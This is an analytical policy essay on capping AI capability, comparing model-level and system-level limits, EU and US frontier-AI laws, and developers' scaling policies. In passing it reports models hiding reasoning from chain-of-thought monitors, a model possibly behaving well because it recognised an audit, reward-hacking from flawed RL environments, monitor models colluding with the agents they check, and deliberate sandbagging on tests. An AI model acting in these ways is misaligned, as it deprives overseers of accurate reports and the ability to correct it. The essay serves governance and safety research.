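The premise about headroom is less secure, because the margin needed varies by task. On Humanity's Last Exam, 11 points was enough to cover the gain from tools. On the finance benchmark in the study of agent teams, an orchestrator raised the average score of Google's models by 46 points. To keep such teams at or below 50%, a regulator who simply subtracted the gain would have to cap single models at 4%. In Minecraft planning, where teams didn't help, the margin could be zero. A single margin for every task would have to be the largest one, which would forbid models that are useful and harmless at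 most other work.

A reliable checker makes the problem worse, because the headroom then depends on how many attempts an operator can run. If a system makes k independent attempts and should succeed at most half the time, each attempt's success rate can be at most 1 − 0.5^(1/k). To be 95% confident that a model meets this limit, testers need about 4.3 × k attempts without a success.

| Attempts the operator can afford | Highest permitted success rate per attempt | Failures in a row needed to show compliance |
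|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 43 |
| 300 | 0.23% | about 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.007% | about 43,000 |

These figures are for a single task. A regulator worried about hacking would need similar figures for every kind of attack, and would have to guess how much the richest operator might spend. The amount spent matters even without an exact checker. On many reasoning tests, giving a model a hundred times as much computation raises its score from about 20% to about 80%.

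Defenders of model caps can answer that regulators can set a separate margin for each subject, with a wide one for hacking and a narrow one for planning. Regulators can also measure some of the headroom directly by testing each model in the best scaffold available, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend for other reasons. The cap would still apply to models, but regulators would judge them by what systems can do. These tests improve the estimate, but only for scaffolds that exist at the time. If better ones appear later, a regulator can withdraw a model that runs on a company's servers but not one whose weights are public.

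The best argument for a cap on models is that lowering it usually lowers what systems can do, even when it fails to keep them under a stated level. At the least, systems that rely on repeated attempts will need more of them to succeed. A model cap can therefore be worth having when h is unknown, but in that case a regulator shouldn't promise that no system will exceed the ceiling.

### If the worry is hidden reasoning

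How much it matters if a composite system exceeds the ceiling depends on the ceiling's purpose. One worry is that a single very capable model might reason in ways people can't see and pursue aims its developer never intended. Another is that people might use AI to cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down a power grid, regardless of how the AI reasons. A composite of weak models that outperforms a strong one may reduce the first risk but increase the second.

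Pachocki's limits mainly address hidden reasoning, since they would last only until people could monitor AI better. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which works best when the model has to write down its reasoning to solve the problem. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Pachocki and others at OpenAI, finds that models with lower pretraining loss can do more reasoning without writing it out. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Low loss is therefore a fairly direct sign of the danger, so a limit on loss is much better suited to limiting hidden reasoning than to limiting capability in general.

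For the same reason, some researchers consider composites of weaker models safer. Paul Christiano, whose HCH is an idealised version of such a composite, argued in 2023 that if people are going to build AI of a given ability, an agent that works through steps people can read is safer than a larger model that does more of the work internally. Suppose the shop could find its billing fault with either one very strong model that names the cause at once or a dozen weaker ones that search, report and question one another. The second system would leave a record of which files each model read and what pointed to the time zone. A model with a hidden aim would have trouble pursuing it over many steps in that system, because each call does little thinking and can pass on only what it writes.

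Eric Drexler reached a similar view from a different starting point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The report describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as designing a circuit or translating a document, and then stops. Together they could do nearly anything, including develop new services, although none would need to be a general agent with long-term goals of its own. Someone who accepts this picture would welcome a system that exceeded the cap on its components, because it would show that people can have the capability without building the dangerous kind of model.

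The safety of such a composite depends on the models exchanging readable messages and on somebody reading them, and a model cap requires neither. Models could pass each other long lists of numbers instead of sentences, and an operator might prefer that if it were faster. There may also be too many messages for people to read. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work exchanged 2.7 million, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about 22 years of full-time work. In practice, other models would do most of the reading, and even models from different developers often miss the same problems.

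The messages may also be misleading. The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. The study treats this control only as an imperfect sign of how hard the model is to monitor. Still, a team of agents trained intensively to work together could be less transparent than its messages suggest.

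One of Kaplan's objections to the limit on loss is that developers who can't improve pretraining may take smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan regards as the riskier part of training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and that a reward mistake in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores or otherwise behave badly. In an automated audit of four models that went through later training together, the ones with stronger base models misbehaved less. Their scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

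Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for the auditors. The evidence covers only four models, and none of them had the small base and extreme reinforcement learning that Kaplan expects under a cap. Kaplan accepts that lower loss allows more hidden reasoning but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Nobody has compared the two risks directly. For now, anyone who caps pretraining to keep reasoning visible should also limit how much reinforcement learning developers can add, because the cap may otherwise produce models that are harder to trust.

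### If the worry is what AI does in the world

It matters little to a power company whether one brilliant model or a thousand mediocre ones took down its grid. For a regulator trying to prevent that outcome, the capability of the whole system is what matters. A record of every message helps only if someone can act on it in time.

Tomašev and colleagues apply this argument to general intelligence. If it first appears in a network of agents that each fall well short of it, every model in the network could pass its developer's tests, and no developer would have built a generally intelligent system. They therefore want safeguards on the interactions between agents. Their main proposal is to have agents trade with one another in controlled digital economies, partly or wholly closed off from the real one, with market rules, auditable records, and reputations that agents can lose. A model cap would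 make each agent in such a network weaker, but it would not limit the number of agents or what they exchange.

The patchwork is still mostly a forecast. The teams researchers have measured often did no better than a single agent with the same budget, but those teams and their budgets were small. The Navier–Stokes run better shows what a rich operator can organise, although it used copies of a very strong model, not weak ones. No network of weak models has clearly reached general ability so far, but there is no good reason to think that it's impossible.

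*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes dangers that arise even if the network is no more capable than its members. It sorts the failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in one another's way; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where agents cooperate against the interests of the people they affect. For example, two shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without either shop asking them to. Capping the capability of models or systems is the wrong way to prevent this, because setting prices takes little skill. Collusion also weakens the argument for readable composites, because the models that check the messages might cooperate with the ones that write them.

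*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) adds experimental evidence that models which appear safe when tested one at a time can be harmful when someone deliberately misuses them together.

Supporters of model caps can answer that a rule for whole systems is only as effective as its enforcement. Regulators know who trains the largest models, but a composite may exist for one afternoon on rented computers in another country. A weak rule that covers every model might then prevent more harm than a strict one that most operators ignore. This is a good reason to keep a cap on models, but a less persuasive reason to rely on it alone. The systems with the largest headroom need a great deal of computing power. Running ten thousand agents for several days, for example, produces a large data centre bill, which regulators can trace more easily than a scaffold.

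The bill is less useful when several operators split it. In a network like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe, one company may own the agent that finds documents, another the agent that analyses them, and a third the program that hires both for a few seconds at a time. Each company could truthfully report that it runs one modest agent on a model that complies with the cap.

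## What current laws and company policies regulate: models, systems or developers

Suppose a firm that has never trained a model rents three from different vendors, one good at writing code, one at chemistry and one at planning. The firm writes an orchestrator, adds search and code execution, and sells the system in Europe and the United States. The system outperforms each of the three models. Each vendor used 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model. That is just under 10²⁵, where the European Union's strictest duties for AI models normally begin, and far under the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

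These laws mostly require developers to assess dangers, take precautions and report to the authorities. None of them caps capability, but any future cap would probably be based on their definitions, which determine whether anyone has to examine the firm's system.

### Models and systems in European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions. An AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The firm's product is therefore a general-purpose AI system containing three general-purpose models.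 Agents have no separate category because the European Commission thinks the existing definitions cover them.

The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares one model with another, it does not obviously cover a capability that appears only when several models work together.

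The EU AI Act uses training compute as a shortcut for classifying models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations and as a systemic risk above 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model below the upper threshold, based partly on the tools the model can use, but it can only designate individual models. The three vendors used a combined 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the upper threshold, but the Act counts each model separately.

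The vendors still have some duties because their models are well above 10²³. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that providers must document technical information about their models and supply it to companies that build on them and, on request, to the Commission. The firm therefore receives three sets of documents, but the vendors don't learn from this process what the combination can do.

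The firm is a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company whose AI system integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's. The Act regulates systems mainly by their purpose. If the firm sold its system for screening job applicants, it would have to meet the rules for high-risk uses once they apply. It must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI. However, a system does not trigger any duty by becoming more capable than its parts.

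A regulator could also argue that three models and an orchestrator might count as one large model, since the Act doesn't define the standalone term "AI model". This argument seems weak, because the product has a user interface, which the Commission treats as a component of a system.

### What the Code of Practice requires of testers

The Act leaves open how providers should test models with systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that offers one way to comply. The relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but it requires them to consider systems too. Their assessments should include the software into which people may foreseeably build the model and the computing power available for running it. In the Code, "model" also covers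 versions with access to different tools, and the list of possible sources of risk includes access to other AI models.

The Code sets two minimum standards for testing. Testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also test the model in the way it is expected to be used, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools. To do this, they consider the systems the provider plans, as well as systems others have built on similar models if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

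The amount of testing needed depends on how much money misusers have, and the Code's testing rules don't specify a budget. Its rules on protecting model weights, however, describe outside attackers with about ten experienced professionals and up to €1 million. If such a group spent the full €1 million on independent attempts at one task with a reliable checker, testers would need about 4.3 times as many attempts, by the earlier calculation. All of those attempts would have to fail for testers to be 95% confident that the group would succeed no more than half the time. At the same price per attempt, testing that one task would cost about €4.3 million.

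Providers must also add a safety margin for anything the tests missed and for capability gains after the assessment, but the Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most kinds of test, whereas engineers can keep improving a scaffold for years.

The Code therefore also requires a provider to update its report if the model's capabilities have changed materially, for example through additional tools or more computing power at the time of use. The provider must also update it if people materially change how they build the model into systems, or if better testing methods cast doubt on the old results. So a new scaffold can require a new assessment even if the weights are the same. If the provider makes such a change itself, it must finish the assessment before release. If outsiders build the scaffold, the provider has a "reasonable"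 time to finish the assessment after becoming aware of the problem, which may be too late for a model with public weights.

None of this applies to the three vendors, because their models each used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If one vendor had used 2 × 10²⁵, it would have to test its model with realistic tools, perhaps including the other vendors' models, but the firm would still have no such duty. European law therefore covers a composite system's capability only when one component is above the threshold, and only as far as that component's provider can foresee the system.

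The experts who led the drafting want fewer models above the threshold. They assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold or using measures other than compute. A higher threshold would exempt companies whose models are ordinary by then, but firms like this one would also have more components available that nobody has tested inside a system.

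### One definition in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models with "materially identical" threshold definitions, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

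According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold so far. The article cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California's law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the European definition of an AI *system*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Read literally, the definition could cover the firm's whole composite. If the three vendors had each used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a lawyer might add them up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and call the composite a frontier model. But the lawyer would also have to identify a frontier developer, and the firm has trained nothing, while each vendor has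 trained only a model below the threshold. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, count a group of persons acting in concert as a "person". Three vendors that planned the combination together might therefore be easier to regulate under these two laws than three that only shared a customer.

All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

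The legislators clearly knew that people combine models with other software, because they defined "deploying" a model to include making it available for such combination. But they placed the duties on the company that supplies the model. They also excluded harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion is sensible when a criminal uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, but it is harder to apply when an attack needed a plan from one model, code from another and a checker to pick out the one attempt in a thousand that worked.

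A developer must produce a new report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and large developers define "substantial" in their own frameworks, so a better scaffold doesn't automatically require a new report. These laws do cover composites that a large developer builds for its own use, because large developers must assess catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must also normally send the state a summary every three months. A run like OpenAI's, with ten thousand agents, would fall under this duty if the model was above the threshold.

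| Party | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three vendors | Documents its own model | No duties |
| The firm that joins the models | Follows rules for particular uses, none based on capability | No duties |
| A vendor whose model passes the threshold | Tests the model with realistic tools and manages systemic risk | Publishes reports and, if large, a risk framework |

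The gap is partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need more legislation. New York narrowed its law too. According to JD Supra, the version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amended text in March 2026, which uses California's definition and has no separate rule for these smaller models.

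### What the companies' own policies cover

The leading developers also have voluntary frameworks for what they will do when AI reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association, describes the tests used in these frameworks as procedures that developers conduct on frontier models. For a model behind the frontier, a comparison is usually enough. For example, if it consistently scores lower on biology tests than a model already considered safe, the developer can conclude that its biological risk is acceptable.

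This reasoning is weaker for components. Suppose all three vendors show that their models score below the same safe model in every subject. An orchestrator that chooses one model for each subject can't beat the safe model's averages, but one that chooses well for each question can, because the three models succeed on different questions. A scaffold that makes many attempts and checks them can also beat those averages.

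Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states its main thresholds in terms of "AI systems". One covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress accelerates to at least twice its earlier pace, probably because AI is doing the research. This second test suits composites unusually well, because it applies whether the acceleration comes from better weights or better orchestration.

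Anthropic's reporting duties, however, are tied to models. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a further analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A large improvement in a scaffold around an old model doesn't clearly meet either condition, although the second might be read to cover it. Otherwise, Anthropic wouldn't have to report the improvement until the next regular report, and it would appear there only if the testers used the new scaffold.

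Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some tests had not used basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, according to the policy history in Anthropic (2026). It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but admitted that it could not confidently predict how large a safety buffer should be.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists older versions of the other two frameworks: OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. OpenAI's 2025 text set its thresholds for models but came closest to making the scaffold part of the test. It called for the best scaffolds available at the time, and it treated any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get out of the model. It also covered some new agent systems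 and significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise set "critical capability levels" for models, and had testers add scaffolding so that they would also assess systems people were likely to build.

| Framework | Thresholds stated for | Scaffold in tests | New assessment when only the scaffold improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI systems, and models in part of the research threshold | Chosen by Anthropic | At the next regular report |
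| OpenAI (April 2025) | Models | Best available | When deployment changes significantly, or as needed |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Models | Suited to likely systems | Code of Practice applies |

All three companies signed the Code of Practice in 2025, so its rule about additional tools applies to each of them in Europe, whatever its own framework requires. But tests may still greatly understate what a determined operator can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests with the Code, cites biological and chemical tests that gave a model five attempts. At a success rate of 1%, five attempts give about a 5% chance of at least one success, compared with 95% for the 300 attempts in the earlier example.

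The firm with three rented models has made none of these promises, and each vendor might have made them only about its own products. Anthropic's policy also allows it to argue from marginal risk, meaning that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' AI already poses. The policy sets conditions, including board approval when the argument plays a major role. If the firm could replace any of its three models with a similar one, every vendor could truthfully make this argument even though the combination was dangerous.

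### Is safety a property of a model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption behind most of these rules. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email to a company's staff can't tell whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster. The text may be the same in both cases, and the harm may come from a link the fraudster adds later. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as the filters email services already run, should be outside the model.

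This argument is stronger for composite systems. A request to one model for a list of chemical suppliers looks harmless, and only the orchestrator has the plan that the list serves. Vendors can't solve this by training their models to refuse more, because each model receives only a fragment of the task.

But some dangers have no later safeguard comparable to a spam filter. If a model could guide an amateur through making a new pathogen, society would have no easy and reliable way to stop the result. Limiting the model's capabilities reduces the risk in every context, including those nobody foresaw. The argument also deals mainly with misuse by people, and less with models that pursue their own aims. So it is a good reason not to certify a model as safe in general, but a weaker reason to stop limiting models' dangerous capabilities.

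### Regulating the organisation

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest AI developers as organisations, much as governments supervise banks, instead of attaching duties to each model. The rules could apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, for example a billion dollars a year. Regulators could then examine how a company secures its weights, what it does with models it hasn't released, and how it decides that something is safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a training-compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, partly because models now gain so much from computation when they are used. A spending threshold would also spare small companies that happen to train one large model.

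The state laws already regulate developers to some extent. Their heaviest duties concern how a company governs itself and apply only above $500 million in revenue. But the laws cover only companies that have trained a frontier model, so a company with a hundred billion dollars in revenue that only rents models has no duties under them. Under a pure spending rule, the three vendors might be supervised even though each of their models is below 10²⁵, and a supervisor could ask what customers were building with those models. The rule would also cover a large developer's internal teams of agents, and no one would have to decide whether they amount to a new model.

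The main weakness of the proposal is that dangerous capability doesn't always stay inside large organisations. A small company can download open weights, train a cheap copy of a stronger model, or write an orchestrator. The firm in the example may employ twenty engineers and spend almost nothing that an accountant would class as AI research, so it would escape this rule as it escapes the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that the worst risks will probably appear first in the companies that spend the most. That is plausible for new models but less convincing for composites, because the vendors pay for training and the firm pays only to run the result. A regulator could lower the spending threshold enough to include the firm, but would then also supervise thousands of ordinary software companies, unless the rule counted the computing power a company uses to run models.

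## How a ceiling on a whole deployed system could be defined

A spending threshold determines which companies a regulator supervises, but it puts no limit on what their systems can do. To write such a limit, suppose the regulator measures one dangerous skill, such as breaking into a power company's computers, on an ability scale, and wants no system to score above 100. Five rules could serve that aim:

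1. Margin rule: no developer may release a model that scores above 100 minus a margin for what tools, scaffolds and teams can add.
2. Configuration rule: nobody may run a model except in a configuration that testers have measured at 100 or below. A configuration is a particular model with its tools, number of agents and budget.
3. Running-compute rule: no operator may use more than a set amount of computing power, or run more than a set number of copies.
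4. Permission rule: no system may have a tool or permission that isn't on an approved list.
5. Research rule: no developer may spend more than a set share of its computing power on making AI more capable.

Only the margin and configuration rules refer to the score. The other three limit something easier to count, in the hope that this will prevent dangerous systems or keep them from doing much harm.

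### A margin on an invented scale

Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on the scale. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of G then adds 10 × log₁₀ G points. A gain of 5 adds about 7 points and a gain of 20 adds about 13, and both gains are typical of those in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. An operator who combines these two enhancements adds about 20 points if their effects multiply, and about 13 if the smaller one contributes nothing new.

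The margin must also cover the future, because people keep improving scaffolds while the model stays in use. If today's headroom is h, grows by g points a year, and the model stays in use for T years, the highest score the regulator can permit is

100 − (h + gT)

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, tried to estimate how fast these gains grow. Its figures were very rough, and its main conclusion was that the existing data were insufficient and experiments were needed. It also wanted to know how well enhancements combine, and how they affect dangerous skills in particular rather than just the average task. Until there is better data, a regulator has to guess the growth rate. The table below assumes three years of use, with a low guess that the gain doubles every year (3 points a year) and a high guess that it grows fivefold every year (7 points a year).

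| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom today | 13 | 20 |
| Growth over three years | 9 | 21 |
| Margin | 22 | 41 |
| Highest permitted model score | 78 | 59 |

A model that scores 78 has about 80 times the training compute of one that scores 59. If the regulator permits scores up to 78 and the high guess is right, the best systems will reach 119 within three years. If the regulator permits scores only up to 59 and the low guess is right, the best systems will reach only 81, and the rule will have banned many models that could never have exceeded the ceiling.

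Forecasts for real tests differ about as much. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted the scores that the best agents would reach in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and with the most carefully optimised one. The forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a hacking test. The gap was therefore 33 points on the first test and 11 on the second. Even the simple scaffold gave the model some tools, so the gap between a bare model and the optimised scaffold would be wider.

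Apollo Research thinks the gap on Cybench was narrow because few people had tried to optimise scaffolds for it. A small measured gap can therefore reflect a lack of effort, so it is a poor reason to set a small margin for hacking. Apollo found no public results from optimised scaffolds for its test of AI research skill, so it couldn't estimate a gap there.

The dates are just as uncertain. Apollo expected agents with optimised scaffolds to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, six months before agents with ordinary scaffolds. But the 95% interval for the earlier date ran from April 2026 to April 2029, six times as long as the six-month lead. The forecasts also left out most of the benefit of giving models more computation when they are used, and some of the researchers thought that even the high forecasts were too low.

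A developer could also train a model to score badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project would have AI auditors check the developer's research for signs of such training, and it recommends keeping some of the test questions private.

### Approving a configuration

Under a configuration rule, testers measure the whole system, so the regulator doesn't need a forecast. An approval might cover version 3 of a model with web search and code execution, up to 20 agents and up to 5 million tokens per task. An operator who wants to add a tool or run more than 20 agents would need another test.

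The number of possible configurations makes a deployed system hard to test. Twenty optional tools can be combined in about a million ways, before anyone varies the number of agents. Testing only the largest configuration and approving everything smaller could miss the most capable one, because teams of agents often do worse as they grow. Four agents might outperform an approved team of twenty. Testers would have to search for the best configuration within the limits, as a determined operator would.

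The limit on tokens per task also depends on what counts as one task. An operator could split an attack into twenty jobs of 5 million tokens each and pass notes from one job to the next. The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution consisted entirely of short calls that would each look harmless. The budget therefore has to cover either all the runs that contribute to one result, which only the operator can reliably identify, or everything the operator runs in a month.

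Scaffolds also change constantly. If every change required a new test, a company that updates its software each week would always be waiting for approval. Exempting small changes could restore much of the headroom, because the coding agent that rewrote its own scaffold improved through a series of ordinary changes. The test is also becoming less dependable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that the skills needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

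### Limiting how much an operator runs

In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes numbers for the running-compute rule. The rule would cap the total computation behind any output of an AI model at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed of any AI system at 10²⁰ operations per second. Hosts would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. Aguirre equates the reporting speed with very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s, which then cost about $5 million. The speed limit is a hundred times higher, so it corresponds to about $500 million of B200s.

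The counting method in the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suits composite systems well because it includes every computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed the output. This covers the training of every model involved, the preparation of their data, and the work of any other model that produced that data. The count goes back through these steps and stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list four loopholes in ordinary thresholds on training compute: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, expanding a trained model, and using more computation when the model runs. Aguirre's method explicitly covers fine-tuning, training on another model's output, and the computation used to run a model.

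Training and running count toward the same total, so the two limits interact. A model that took 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train has 10²⁶ left. A system of agents that builds on its own earlier work at the maximum speed would use those up in under 12 days, while a single chat would use very few of them.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is a useful test of the speed limit. By the figures given earlier, its 10,000 agents each wrote roughly 40 tokens per second. Generating a token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. If this model used a trillion parameters per token, the agents together ran at about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is less than 1% of Aguirre's speed limit and just under the speed at which hosts would have to report. Even if reading messages and idle chips raised the total a hundredfold, the run would still comply with the speed limit.

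Aguirre chose these numbers to prevent runaway superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent highly disruptive general AI unless the limit is quite low. A limit strict enough to stop 10,000 agents would apply to any company with a hundred or so of the newer chips. It could also unintentionally restrict popular services, because the appendixes use the speed of the whole cluster serving a model as a shortcut for the model's running speed. A chatbot answering millions of unrelated questions would then count as one enormous agent, so the limit should apply only to runs that contribute to the same result.

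A limit on the number of copies would be simpler but easier to avoid, since an operator could run half as many copies at twice the speed.

Any fixed compute limit also weakens over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, after five years each permitted operation would achieve as much as nearly a hundred did at the start. Such gains let more people reach a given performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and let each of them reach better performance, which they call the performance effect. Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for these gains.

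Enforcement could rely partly on the chips. A chip can carry a secret key, and the time it takes to answer a signed message gives its maximum possible distance. Other features could restrict which chips it connects to, cap its speed, or require a new licence after a certain amount of work. David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what data centres are doing aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

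### Limiting what a system may touch

A permission rule restricts a system's actions rather than its ability. It might let a system read documents and run code on a sealed computer, but require a person's approval before it sends messages to strangers, moves money, orders biological materials or starts more agents. An auditor can check a list of permissions much more easily than an ability score, and the list stays the same when the model improves.

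Permissions can combine, just as skills can. If one agent may read a company's private files and another may send email, neither can leak the files alone, but they can do it together if they can exchange messages. The rule therefore has to apply to the combined permissions of all agents that can communicate.

A more basic weakness is that some dangerous results are just text. The Navier–Stokes agents produced their proof without any tools for acting on the outside world. A system with the same permissions might work out how to make a new pathogen, and a person could then carry out the instructions.

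*Keep the Future Human* includes a related proposal in its appendixes, based on liability instead of a ban. Companies would be liable for harm from highly capable, general and autonomous AI even if they had not been careless. They could return to fault-based liability by showing, for example, that a system was "narrow", with a fixed and limited set of tasks, or "passive", with very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human control. A passive system must remain so "even under modest modification". Few current language models would qualify as passive on their own, because someone could turn them into agents with a scaffold written in an afternoon. A system might qualify if the company kept control of both the model and its scaffold.

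### Limiting the compute spent on improvement

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a research rule. A company would log every job on its chips and classify each one by whether it helps make AI more capable. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Any job that improves capabilities would count in full, even if it also improves safety. The table shows the paper's example of a company before and after the change.

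| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would slow the approach to a ceiling without setting one. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting regime.

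A simple model helps to show how much a cap of this kind might slow progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% with labour unchanged would reduce the rate to about 51% of what it was. But running AI researchers also takes compute, which the cap would count. If AI did all the research and its labour fell in proportion, the rate would drop to 23% of what it was. A cap on the share also allows more research compute as a company grows. A company that doubled its total compute every year would regain its original research compute in a little over two years.

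The rule depends on what counts as improving capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would give the company no reason to prefer safety research. They treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That is sensible for slowing the training of new models, but it could miss a better scaffold, which may need little more than a programmer and a few test runs.

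Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes. A company could, without lying outright, use computing power outside its own records or classify capabilities research as something else. As an example of the first, the AI Futures Project describes an outside firm that generates training data and sells it back to the developer, so that research looks like customer service. It suggests banning developers from buying such data or training on customers' conversations. To discourage the second, it would require companies to publish nearly all the results and code from their safety research, since a company gains little from capabilities research that its rivals can read.

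Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

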